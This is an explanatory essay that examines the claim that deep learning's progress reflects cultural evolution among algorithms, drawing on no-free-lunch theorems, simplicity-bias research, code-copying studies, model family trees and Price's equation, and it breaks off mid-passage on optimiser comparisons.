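# Cultural evolution as an explanation of progress in deep learning

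## What is cultural evolution meant to explain about deep learning?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function called the activation function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are learned from examples rather than set by hand. Training starts with random weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual method for repeating these steps is stochastic gradient descent.

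Apart from the data, a trained model depends on its architecture and its training recipe. The architecture is the network's structure, including its layers, their connections and the operations they perform. The training recipe is everything else that turns an architecture into a trained model, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the schedule of step sizes, the starting weights, measures to discourage memorising the examples, and many numerical settings. Two architectures come up constantly in the history of the field. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence such as a sentence one element at a time and carries a running memory forward, with learned gates that control what enters and leaves the memory. A transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention that lets each position in a sequence draw directly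 on the others. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most work on language.

In the 1960s neural networks could not solve nonlinear problems. By the end of the 1980s they could recognise handwritten digits, in the 1990s they played strong backgammon, and in 2012 they began to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Kaznatcheev and Kording argued in a May 2022 preprint, *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, that this progress is the result of cultural evolution. They use the term for the way researchers have varied, copied and dropped algorithms over the decades. Most explanations of deep learning's success ask which features of a recent algorithm make it work, but Kaznatcheev and Kording argued that the success belongs to the whole population of algorithms and should be explained at that level.

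### How a trait works and why it exists

Their title adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky about biology, and their first example is a cup of coffee. Caffeine is an arrangement of 24 atoms. It is similar enough to adenosine, a substance that makes people sleepy, to occupy adenosine's receptors in the brain, but different enough not to cause sleepiness. That fully explains how caffeine works, but the fit still looks like a miracle, since almost no random arrangement of 24 atoms would do the same. It stops looking like one once we know that the coffee plant evolved caffeine as a defence against insects, that insects share some of their brain chemistry with humans, and that people kept consuming the herbs that had an effect on them.

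Kaznatcheev and Kording want to separate the same two kinds of explanation in deep learning. A trait here is a feature that algorithms can share or lack, such as a particular activation function. One can explain how a trait works by pointing to the algorithm and the data, and why it exists by tracing it to earlier algorithms and the people who kept it. The two explanations do not compete, so showing exactly how a trait works does not refute an account of its origin.

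The analogy depends, though, on the assumption that the field's successful designs are hard to derive and easier to find by keeping what happened to work. History helps explain caffeine because a good fit would have been so improbable without it. If engineers could have derived a good activation function from first principles, its history would explain little.

### Three hallmarks

The study of cultural evolution is older than deep learning. In *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel*, Mesoudi (2017) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning. Cultural evolution is change over time in a population of socially transmitted things, through variation, inheritance and selection. It need not match genetic evolution in detail. People can deliberately improve a practice before passing it on (guided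 variation), and they can take ideas from anyone, not only their parents. Mesoudi still thinks there are enough parallels to justify an evolutionary theory, and proposes judging it by whether methods from evolutionary biology, suitably modified, explain anything that other methods don't.

Kaznatcheev and Kording treat each year's papers and code at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's large annual conferences, as one generation. They claim to see three hallmarks of evolution there:

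- variation: the algorithms of a given year differ in their traits;
- heritability: later algorithms take traits from earlier ones;
- differential survival: some traits spread and others fade.

The illustration uses two activation functions. Tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The figure is schematic and contains no counts. It shows each NeurIPS year as a row of papers labelled with traits, with arrows from older papers to the newer ones they inspired. Down the rows, ReLU becomes common while tanh starts to disappear.

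Even if counts showed that a trait had become more common, they would not show why. A trait can spread because it does something useful (selection) or because people happened to copy it (drift). Mesoudi cites first names as a cultural trait whose changes fit the pattern of drift. Variation and copying are easy to see in machine-learning papers. Selection for performance is the hallmark that would explain progress, but a rise in popularity alone cannot establish it.

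Kaznatcheev and Kording's thesis is easy to confuse with two related ideas. One is evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that mutate and select candidate solutions inside a computer. In Kaznatcheev and Kording's account, the population consists of published algorithms, and human researchers vary and copy them. The other is a theory that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposed a decade earlier in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012). Bengio started from the observation that networks in training often get stuck at settings that no small adjustment can improve. He conjectured that human brains have the same trouble when they learn abstract concepts, and that language and culture help them escape because other people's ideas act as hints. Kaznatcheev and Kording argue in the opposite direction, using a theory of culture to explain neural networks.

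### Two kinds of data, and the free lunch

Kaznatcheev and Kording's most ambitious claim is that a deep-learning algorithm receives data through two channels. One is the training set. The other, "perhaps more important", is the record of what did and did not work in the past, which is built into the algorithm's design before training begins. They call cultural evolution a "meta-algorithm" by which the population learns about its environment.

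They support this with the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s that David Wolpert began. Suppose a task has four possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and a learner has the labels of three. Two labellings fit those three labels but differ on the fourth input, so whatever the learner predicts is right under one and wrong under the other. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner, including deep learning, scores 50 per cent on inputs outside its training data, which is no better than guessing. Since deep learning plainly does better than guessing on real problems, it must contain assumptions, known as inductive biases, that suit those problems. Kaznatcheev and Kording argue that these biases came from the field's history of trial and selection.

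The theorem's author gives them some help. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the performance of an algorithm as a sum over possible problems. If $P(f)$ is the probability that the world poses problem $f$, the chance that algorithm $A$ reaches performance $\phi$ is

$$P(\phi \mid A) = \sum_f P(\phi \mid f, A)\,P(f).$$

The first factor describes the algorithm and the second describes the world, so success depends on how well they match. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. He presumes that thousands of person-years of research have produced algorithms that match the instances researchers care about. This closely resembles the second channel, in a different field.

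But Wolpert also makes a point that weakens the argument. Suppose one scientist uses cross-validation, testing several algorithms on held-out data and keeping the best one, while another keeps the worst one. Each scientist is following a fixed rule that leads from data to predictions, so each counts as a learning algorithm under the theorem, and they perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The same applies to a research community that keeps whatever scored well last year. Kaznatcheev and Kording write that the historical channel helps algorithms "get around" the theorem, which is too strong, because past success is informative only if future problems resemble past ones. The argument still works if we assume this resemblance. Wolpert himself remarks that nobody debates the assumption, although nobody has managed to formalise it either.

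Under this assumption, selection by past results is surprisingly reliable. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider picking the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate a more than 99 per cent chance that the chosen model's error on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out ones. A field can therefore test an enormous number of designs on a shared benchmark and still get a fairly accurate estimate of the best design's error, as long as the source of the examples stays the same.

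### Would a taste for simplicity do instead?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that many standard learning methods are generic procedures that take a set of assumptions as input alongside the data, and can only be expected to do as well as possible relative to those assumptions. The architecture of a modern neural network supplies few such assumptions, because it excludes very little. Image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a great many functions agree with any training set, and the useful bias must lie in which of these functions training produces. The leading candidate for this bias is a general preference for simple functions. If that preference were enough, a long record of what worked would be needed to explain much less.

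Goldblum and colleagues argue from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all random data are incompressible. At most one random string of bits in about 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than itself. The theorem's average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which real datasets do not resemble. Networks also favour simple patterns, even before training. When the team generated sequences from randomly initialised copies of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, simple repeating patterns appeared exponentially more often than complex ones. In a more telling experiment, they took tables of data from areas such as airline delays and click prediction, rearranged each row as an image, and fed the images to a convolutional network, an architecture designed for vision. The network generalised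 well even though the data had no spatial structure, so its success did not come from the features that vision researchers had built into the architecture to handle photographs.

The preference for simplicity depends on the components a network is built from, so it is less of a problem for the second channel than it first appears. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many small networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, using frequency among other measures. Practically all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Two other popular components also push towards simplicity: residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside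 one. The team also built a network with no preference among frequencies, which gradient descent could train but which was practically useless. An earlier paper, *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019), had also found that the simplicity of random networks depends crucially on the activation function, the depth and the spread of the random weights.

So simplicity is a property of particular components, and researchers chose those components. Teney and colleagues say that the popularity of these components "likely reflects the collective search" for architectures that do well on real data. This is a small version of Kaznatcheev and Kording's thesis, and it involves the same two activation functions. But Teney and colleagues offer it as a conjecture in their conclusion, and their experiments contain no historical evidence. They also observe that researchers mostly credit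 ReLU with a numerical advantage, which is that it keeps the training signal from fading as it passes back through many layers. If they are right on both points, the field may have kept ReLU for a benefit that few people had in mind when they adopted it, which can happen under selection but generally not under deliberate design.

The simplicity bias may suit some tasks better than others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a program learn activation functions for particular tasks. On images, the best functions were nearly identical to ReLU and the similar GELU. On several other tasks, the learned functions favoured more complexity and beat ReLU. This would be expected if the field had tuned its components largely on images, but it fits equally well with ReLU having been found early by luck.

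Simplicity also leaves the question open. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that classical learning theory proves a link between small classes of models and reliable generalisation, but that they know of no comparable theorem for individual simple functions. Calling the preference for simple functions Occam's razor makes an assumption about the world, or about how people collect datasets, sound like a principle of method. Kaznatcheev and Kording's case therefore supports a fairly modest conclusion. The no-free-lunch argument shows that good biases had to come from somewhere, and the work on activation functions makes the field's history a plausible source of an important one. Their case cannot establish how much that history has passed on beyond a preference for simplicity.

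### The rival explanations

There are three other common explanations of progress in deep learning. The first is that a few architectures, above all the transformer, were decisive and the rest is detail. The second is that progress came from larger and better training sets, which would have improved the results of many different algorithms. The third is that progress came from growing computing power. The best-known statement of this view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods able to exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight.

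A defender of cultural evolution can accept a weak version of each, since somebody had to find, copy and keep the architectures that make good use of data and computation. The disagreement is about how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from one invention that arrived more or less whole, the history of the population adds little beyond the date of that invention. The history matters much more if the improvement came from many changes that researchers copied and combined, or if, as Kaznatcheev and Kording also suggest, some inventions made later ones easier. Later researchers have measured gains in efficiency that are relevant here. Kaznatcheev and Kording leave such measurement to others, calling their account "decisively qualitative" and comparing themselves to early naturalists who did not yet know about DNA.

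## What does one algorithm inherit from another?

Biologists could study heredity long before they knew about DNA, because they usually knew which animals were the parents. If tall parents tend to have tall offspring, height is heritable to some degree, whatever the mechanism. In deep learning, the parents are harder to identify. A new model may combine the architecture from one paper with the optimiser from another, build on code from a public repository, and keep most of the software library's default numerical settings.

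Kaznatcheev and Kording ask what passes from one year's papers to the next, how heritable particular traits are, and whether anyone can find the "genes" that encode them. They leave all three questions open. They say only that the gene "is not as simple as the code base or the manuscript text" and leave finding it to later work.

### Text, code and weights

Algorithms inherit from one another through both text and code. A paper's text or pseudocode (an outline of a program written for human readers) can carry an idea to someone who then writes their own program. The advice to replace tanh with ReLU fits in a sentence. But descriptions leave things out, so two groups working from the same one will write programs that differ in many details. Copying the code preserves those details, including choices that nobody thought worth mentioning. Yet two programs can use the same idea without sharing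 a line of code, so anyone who looked for inheritance only in code would miss much of it. Library defaults, the values a software package uses when the programmer specifies none, can also spread without anyone deciding to copy them.

In *Cultural Evolution in Deep Learning, Some Notes* (2022), a blogger at New Savanna asked whether the description that scientists read was supposed to be the genome. Kaznatcheev replied in the comments that he and Kording were not sure, but expected the heritable material to lie somewhere below that level. This does not fit easily with their definition of development, which covers every step from the description of an algorithm to the trained model. Suppose one group writes a program from pseudocode and another group downloads it. Writing the program was development for the first group, but the second group inherits the result. Each animal, by contrast, has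 to build its own body from a single cell.

Reusing trained weights takes the shortcut further. Someone who fine-tunes a model, continuing its training on new data, starts where the previous training ended, as if a child were born knowing everything its parents had learned. The inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The blogger notes that people sometimes object that culture evolves in Lamarck's way rather than Darwin's, but Mesoudi's definition of cultural evolution allows for Lamarckian inheritance. However, a fine-tuned model resembles its parent because it began as a copy, so the resemblance is little evidence of how researchers pass on designs.

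### Papers or people

Kaznatcheev and Kording treat papers and their code as the population that reproduces, but the population may instead be scientists. In this alternative, which they also describe, researchers learn their trade as doctoral students and postdocs and then write similar papers for the rest of their careers. They borrow a joke from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that compares a tenured academic to a sea squirt, which uses its rudimentary nervous system to find a place to settle for life and then digests its brain.

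The two views make different predictions. Suppose ReLU displaces tanh over ten years. If papers are the unit, researchers who had been using tanh read about ReLU and switched. If scientists are the unit, those researchers kept using tanh, and newcomers who had learned ReLU gradually outnumbered them. The number of papers per year could look the same in both cases, so one would have to follow individual authors through their careers to tell the two apart, which Kaznatcheev and Kording have not done. They say that the right level is unknown and that both probably matter. Choosing scientists would also make their account less precise, since "development" would then mean whatever turns an undergraduate into an active researcher.

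### Copying counted line by line

The most exact measurements of copying come from outside deep learning. Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests in its programming language, MATLAB. Each contest posed a problem too hard for any program to solve exactly in the time available, so entrants could always look for a better approximation. The organisers scored entries mainly on the quality of the result and the speed of the program, with a smaller penalty for complicated code. They then published each entry's score, code and username, and anyone could build on the code. Prizes were nominal, such as a T-shirt, and people competed mostly for reputation.

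Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries from these contests. An average contest had about 120 participants and 2,400 entries. From 2004 the organisers hid other people's code for the first two days, and Miu and colleagues left those days out of their main analysis. They measured the similarity of two entries, $i$ and $k$, by the lines they shared:

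$$\mathrm{CZ}_{ik} = \frac{2\sum_j \min(x_{ij}, x_{kj})}{\sum_j (x_{ij} + x_{kj})},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the number of times line $j$ appears in entry $i$. Two entries of 100 lines each with 80 lines in common score 160/200, or 0.8. Programmers can name their variables almost anything, so identical lines are good evidence of copying. Entries from different contests shared 8 lines on average, while entries in the same contest shared 200.

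Every entry except the first in a contest reused at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8 per cent of entries were at least half new lines. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leader, meaning the best entry so far. Only about 6 per cent of entries beat the leader, but these improvements accumulated, and the best solution in a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first.

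Because the record was complete, Miu and colleagues could also trace each line back to the entry that introduced it. An average entry contained lines from 49 such original sources. When they traced each line only to the most recent entry that had it, the average fell to under three. So contestants typically borrowed from two or three recent entries, which already contained code borrowed from earlier ones. This is how a successful entry came to combine code from an average of 19 people. The study's most useful result for Kaznatcheev and Kording is probably that a population can accumulate the work of many people even if nobody surveys more than a small part of it.

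Most improvements were small. Miu and colleagues call an entry a tweak if it closely resembled the current leader and a leap if it had little in common with it. There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, but 16 for every leap among entries that took the lead. Leaps usually failed, and the most unusual entries included the worst failures. On a scale standardised across contests, a successful leap improved the score by 0.0033 on average and a successful tweak by 0.0003. Sixteen successful tweaks therefore added about 0.0048 for every 0.0033 added by a leap, so tweaks account for roughly three-fifths of the total improvement and leaps for two-fifths. These shares are approximate because the published average for tweaks has only one significant digit.

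A leap in this sense need not be a new idea. Successful leaps drew on slightly more recent entries than successful tweaks did, and Miu and colleagues suggest that leaps often put old code to new use. The measure can also count an inherited idea as new, since a contestant who understood the leader's trick and rewrote it from scratch would look like an innovator. This would be a serious problem in deep learning, where people often take an idea from a paper and write their own code.

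Deep learning differs from the contests in other ways too, so we can't assume the ratio of 16 to 1 applies to it. Contestants worked on one fixed task and saw an agreed score for every published entry, so they always knew whom to copy. They also couldn't add a new kind of function, as happened when neural networks went from recognising digits to writing text.

The same contests offer some evidence on papers versus people. In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) scored each entry's influence by how closely other people's later entries resembled it. Entries by contestants who took the lead at some point were more influential than other people's, even when the entry itself was not a leading one and after allowing for its score. These entries scored 0.135 above a baseline of 0.578. Entries were also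 more influential if the contestant had led a different contest. Miu and colleagues conclude that contestants used prestige as a guide to what was worth copying.

The influence score may exaggerate this effect. Contestants who took the lead also tended to stay closer to the current leader's code, and later entries will resemble a near-copy of the leader whether or not anyone read that copy. If the effect is real, it supports a compromise in which people inherit code, and the author's reputation affects how widely that code spreads. The contests give less support to the sea-squirt theory. The contestants most likely to take the lead varied a great deal in how much they copied, and those who always copied or always went their own way rarely led. But the theory is about careers, and a contest lasts only a week.

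### Family trees on Hugging Face

The closest thing machine learning has to a pedigree comes from Hugging Face, a platform where companies and individuals publish trained models for others to download. Many uploaders tag their model with the name of the one they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million models publicly available on the platform and used these tags to link models to their parents. The deepest of the resulting family trees run to nearly 40 generations.

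One of the smaller trees, for example, starts with IBM's language model granite-3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. The original has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and thirteen are quantised versions, which store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants, and one has many more than the other. Someone who fine-tunes granite-3.1 normally inherits its layers, its vocabulary and the results of IBM's training together, without having to choose any of them.

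Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is a short structured text that lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one per term. A term's number was higher the more often the term appeared in that text and the rarer it was across the platform. The similarity of two models was the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the terms appear in the same proportions and 0 when the texts share no terms. They included only fine-tuned models with a single parent, which gave about 191,000 parent–child pairs. The broad pattern was the same when they tried two other formulas and when they repeated all three on the model cards, the longer documents that describe a model to its users.

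Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child kept any given trait of its parent with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise changed it at random, it would share about 90 per cent of its traits with the parent. Two siblings would both keep the same trait only 81 per cent of the time, so they should be less alike. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction, so siblings move away from the parent together.

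At least part of this has a more mundane explanation. The metadata includes a tag that names the parent. Siblings share this tag, but the parent does not carry it. Laufer and colleagues do not mention removing these tags before comparing the texts, and leaving them in would make siblings look more alike. The similar result from the model cards is only partly reassuring, because a card may also name the parent.

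The evidence for directed change is stronger when they follow single traits. For a trait such as language, where a model can have several values, they defined the mutation rate between a parent with the set of values $t_i$ and a child with the set $t_j$ as

$$m(i,j) = 1 - \frac{|t_i \cap t_j|}{|t_i \cup t_j|}.$$

If the parent supports languages A, B and C and the child supports B, C and D, they share two of the four languages, so the rate is one half. For a trait with only one value, such as the licence, the rate is 0 if the child keeps the parent's value and 1 if the value changes.

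Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases of inheritance. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences in which changes usually ran from earlier licences to later ones. This was the more frequent direction for 132 of the 140 pairs of licences between which changes occurred. If changes had been random, the order would have fitted only about half the pairs. It runs broadly from restrictive and commercial licences to permissive ones, and to "copyleft" licences, which generally require derivatives to stay open. This is odd, because some of the restrictive licences require people to pass their terms on. The licence of Google's Gemma models does, yet people most often replace it with one of two permissive licences that lack such terms. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal trouble. They call these one-way changes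 "drifts", although in evolutionary theory drift usually means change by chance.

Other traits changed in consistent directions. The task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes were consistent with a single ordering of tasks. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their model cards were about half as long. Roughly 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". That wording appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, which add a small set of new weights to an existing model, but not in those of quantised or merged models. Laufer and colleagues think it is a by-product of the software packages people use for fine-tuning. If so, the wording spreads because a tool supplies it and nobody removes it.

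None of this shows that algorithms evolve in Kaznatcheev and Kording's sense. A fine-tuned copy of granite-3.1 is not a new algorithm, and a new licence has no effect on how well a model works. Laufer and colleagues did not examine the weights or the files that specify a model's architecture, though they suggest both for future work. The omission matters for models such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, which are different sizes of one release and presumably share most of their design, but count as unrelated because neither was fine-tuned from the other. Yet a copy with a different licence counts as a descendant with a mutation. For the history of algorithms, a more useful tree would group models by shared design and ignore changes of licence.

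### What is left of the fossil record

Kaznatcheev and Kording hoped that future researchers would find the data for such a tree in public archives. They named the NeurIPS proceedings and Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and benchmark results. They called the website a "rich fossil record". They also wanted to study papers that NeurIPS had rejected, because selection works by elimination and a record of only the survivors is incomplete. The MATLAB contests provided a fuller record because the organisers published the failures along with the successes.

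According to the online-education company Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018, Facebook (now Meta) acquired it in December 2019, and Meta shut it down on 24 July 2025. Users seem to have had little warning. According to a post on the forum CSPaper, researchers discovered on 26 July that the site's address now led to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The address later led to Hugging Face's page of trending papers, which has no comparable tables of benchmark results. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a user named Arnaud asked what would happen to datasets listed on the old site and could find nobody who knew.

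Most of the data appears to have survived. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* contains about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 8,730 methods, 15,000 datasets and 2,250 entries in its file of evaluation tables. The files date from the end of July 2025, and another copy remains on GitHub. A researcher could use them to count how often ReLU or tanh appears in each year's papers, at least up to the closure. But a link between a paper and its code doesn't show where the code came from, and none of the archive's five collections lists which algorithms descend from which.

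In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a new version of Papers with Code. A week later, Niels (2026) reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results and a new "paper lineage" feature, a banner above a paper's abstract that names its predecessor or follow-up. His examples are successive versions of named models, such as Mamba-3 and DINOv2. Descent is easy to record when the authors keep the name, but a component that passes between unrelated projects, as ReLU did, would need a different kind of record.

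## What decides which algorithms survive, and are they the best ones?

Suppose someone rebuilt the missing family tree and knew which earlier papers each paper's algorithm came from. They could see how fast ReLU replaced tanh, but they would still have to work out why. ReLU papers may have had more descendants than tanh papers. Or tanh papers may have had just as many, but the people who built on them switched to ReLU. Around 1970, George Price derived an equation in evolutionary theory that separates these two sources of change.

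### Two ways for a trait to spread

Price's equation compares one generation with the next:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Each ancestor has a trait value $z$. If a paper either has the trait or lacks it, $z$ is 1 or 0, and the mean $\bar{z}$ is the share of papers that have it. The ancestor's fitness, $w$, is its number of descendants, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of an ancestor's descendants minus the ancestor's own value, while $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the mean of the whole population. $E$ is the average over all ancestors. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is the average of $w \times z$ minus $\bar{w} \times \bar{z}$, which is positive when ancestors with the trait have more descendants on average than the rest. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term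 measures transmission, the changes that happen while people copy.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. An ancestor contributes $w$ descendants whose average trait value is $z + \Delta z$, so the new mean is $E(w(z + \Delta z))/\bar{w}$. Subtracting the old mean and rearranging gives the two terms. The equation therefore divides a change that has already happened into two parts, and predicts nothing about next year's papers.

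An invented example shows how the accounts work. Of 100 papers in one year, 30 use ReLU and have two descendants each, and 70 use tanh and have one each. All the descendants of ReLU papers keep ReLU, and seven descendants of tanh papers switch to it. The next generation has 130 papers, 67 of them with ReLU, so ReLU's share has risen from 30 per cent to 51.5 per cent. Average fitness is 1.3. The average of $w \times z$ is 0.6, and subtracting $1.3 \times 0.3$ leaves a covariance of 0.21. Dividing by 1.3 gives 16.2 percentage points from selection. The seven switches among 100 ancestors make $E(w\,\Delta z)$ equal to 0.07, which gives another 5.4 points from transmission. (The unrounded figures add up to 21.5.)

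Real papers have more than one ancestor. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) allows for this by defining an ancestor's fitness as the number of descendants it influenced, however many other influences those descendants had. But the result then depends on what we count as an influence. If the seven authors who switched had each read a ReLU paper, and we count it as an equal second ancestor, half of the 5.4 points moves from transmission to selection. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the equation to collaborative projects to compare the strength of selection forces. Doing the same for neural networks would require the pedigree, which the public archives do not contain.

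The distinction matters more for culture than for genes. Cells copy DNA faithfully, and mutations have no general tendency to be useful, so biologists can usually treat the transmission term as zero and read a steady trend as a sign of selection. People, however, forget things and change things on purpose. Nettle simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and, on average, copied the songs without changing their complexity. In another, they picked teachers at random but filled gaps in their memory with something more predictable. In a third, they preferred the most elaborate singers but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. Average complexity fell in almost the same way in all three simulations.

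A steady rise of ReLU could likewise come from selection for it, from authors who replaced tanh with it as they copied, or from both. If those authors made the change because ReLU worked better (guided variation), the improvement appears in the transmission term. Performance could therefore still have mattered even if the selection term were zero.

### What chance can do

Some papers also have more descendants than others by luck. The covariance is therefore rarely exactly zero in a finite population, even if nobody cares which activation function they copy. Gardner removes luck from the definition of selection by using the expected number of descendants, averaged over all possible outcomes, instead of the actual number. Nobody can observe the expected number, so anyone claiming selection must first rule out drift, the hypothesis that every paper had the same expected number of descendants.

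In the invented example, drift would give each of the 130 new papers a 30 per cent chance of descending from a ReLU paper. The expected number is 39, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{130 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}$, or about 5.2. The actual number, 60, is about four standard deviations above that, so drift is a poor explanation for it.

That calculation assumes 130 independent choices. Suppose instead that 13 laboratories each picked one ancestor at random and wrote ten papers based on it. The expected number is still 39, but the standard deviation is now 16.5, and drift would produce 60 or more about one time in six. Researchers who share a code repository or a library's default settings also copy as a group. Treating each paper as an independent choice can therefore make a trait's success look far less accidental than it was.

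Ruling out drift would not show that ReLU was better. Mesoudi distinguishes copying a trait for its own qualities from copying it because it is common (conformity) or because successful or prestigious people have it. All three can make the covariance positive and count as selection in Price's equation, but only the first depends on what the trait does. In the example, conformity would have helped tanh at first, because it started with 70 per cent of the papers, so ReLU must have had some other advantage. Once more than half the papers used ReLU, conformity would have helped it too.

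### What gets an algorithm copied

Kaznatcheev and Kording ask what selective pressures the field's benchmarks and community standards create, but do not try to answer. A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring, so a stranger can compare two models without trusting either author. The score is for the whole trained model, but people usually copy only part of it. If a paper combines a new kind of layer with unusually careful settings, readers may adopt the layer even though the settings produced the good score. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene with no benefit of its own spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

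Peer reviewers apply a different test. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue that reviewers place a high value on technical novelty, and that authors perhaps respond with complicated models and impressive mathematics. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, as a sober comment on how reviewing works, that his paper needed more equations. The paper that introduced Adam, still the basis of the field's standard optimiser, included a theorem about problems simpler than neural networks. The proof turned out to be wrong, but people kept using Adam. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using statistics from the current batch of examples, spread along with an explanation that Lipton and Steinhardt consider too vague to be true or false. These cases suggest that an algorithm passes through two filters. Its mathematics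 may help it get published, but people who try to build on it soon find out whether it works in training.

Researchers who try a method also learn how hard it is to use. One that works on the first attempt with its default settings will often spread faster than a slightly better one that needs weeks of adjustment. Popularity then adds to its advantage, because people write faster code for it, test its settings and learn what to do when it fails. It may eventually be the better choice for a newcomer, even if its only initial advantage was an early start.

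In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can also succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is her main example. Researchers had many of its essentials by the end of the 1980s, but it took off only when they could run it on graphics chips, which were designed for video games and perform many multiplications at once. The same chips suit transformers better than LSTMs, since a transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once. Hooker worries that designing chips around today's successful algorithms makes it more expensive to try others.

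Fitness is always relative to an environment, so an algorithm that wins this lottery because it runs fast on existing chips is better for anyone who owns those chips. But the losing ideas were not necessarily bad, because they might have done well on different machines.

### Credit for the wrong change

A more damaging objection is that the field often misidentifies the best algorithm, even for the hardware it has. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that researchers frequently propose several changes at once without an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributes. In their best example, Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of reported improvements in language modelling and found that the gains came from better numerical settings, not from the elaborate new architectures that the original papers had credited. When they tuned all the models with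 equal care, a plain LSTM, hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google ran a broader test, reported in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They implemented many published modifications of the transformer in one codebase and compared them on common language tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in the codebase the team was using. Narang and colleagues conjectured that gains may depend heavily on implementation details.

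If that is right, some of these modifications did work, but only in the setups where their inventors had tuned them, much as a gene may help only in combination with certain others. Reviewers and editors had accepted the modifications, but most people who built language models had copied few of them. For a claim about which algorithms survive, this lack of adoption matters more than the fact that the modifications were published.

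### Optimisers after a fair tuning

The best recent measurements come from the competition to replace AdamW, a refinement of Adam and for years the standard optimiser for language models. AdamW adjusts its step size separately for each weight. Newer rivals such as Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Any update to that matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe a set of directions and $\Sigma$ gives the update's strength in each. Muon replaces this with approximately $UV^\top$, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction.

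Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals on transformers of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained on one to eight times as much text as a common standard of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. In the smaller experiments, they tuned each optimiser by changing one numerical setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly reduced the error, and repeating until nothing helped. They used those results to narrow the search and to predict good settings for the largest models.

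To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error $L$ at each model size as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

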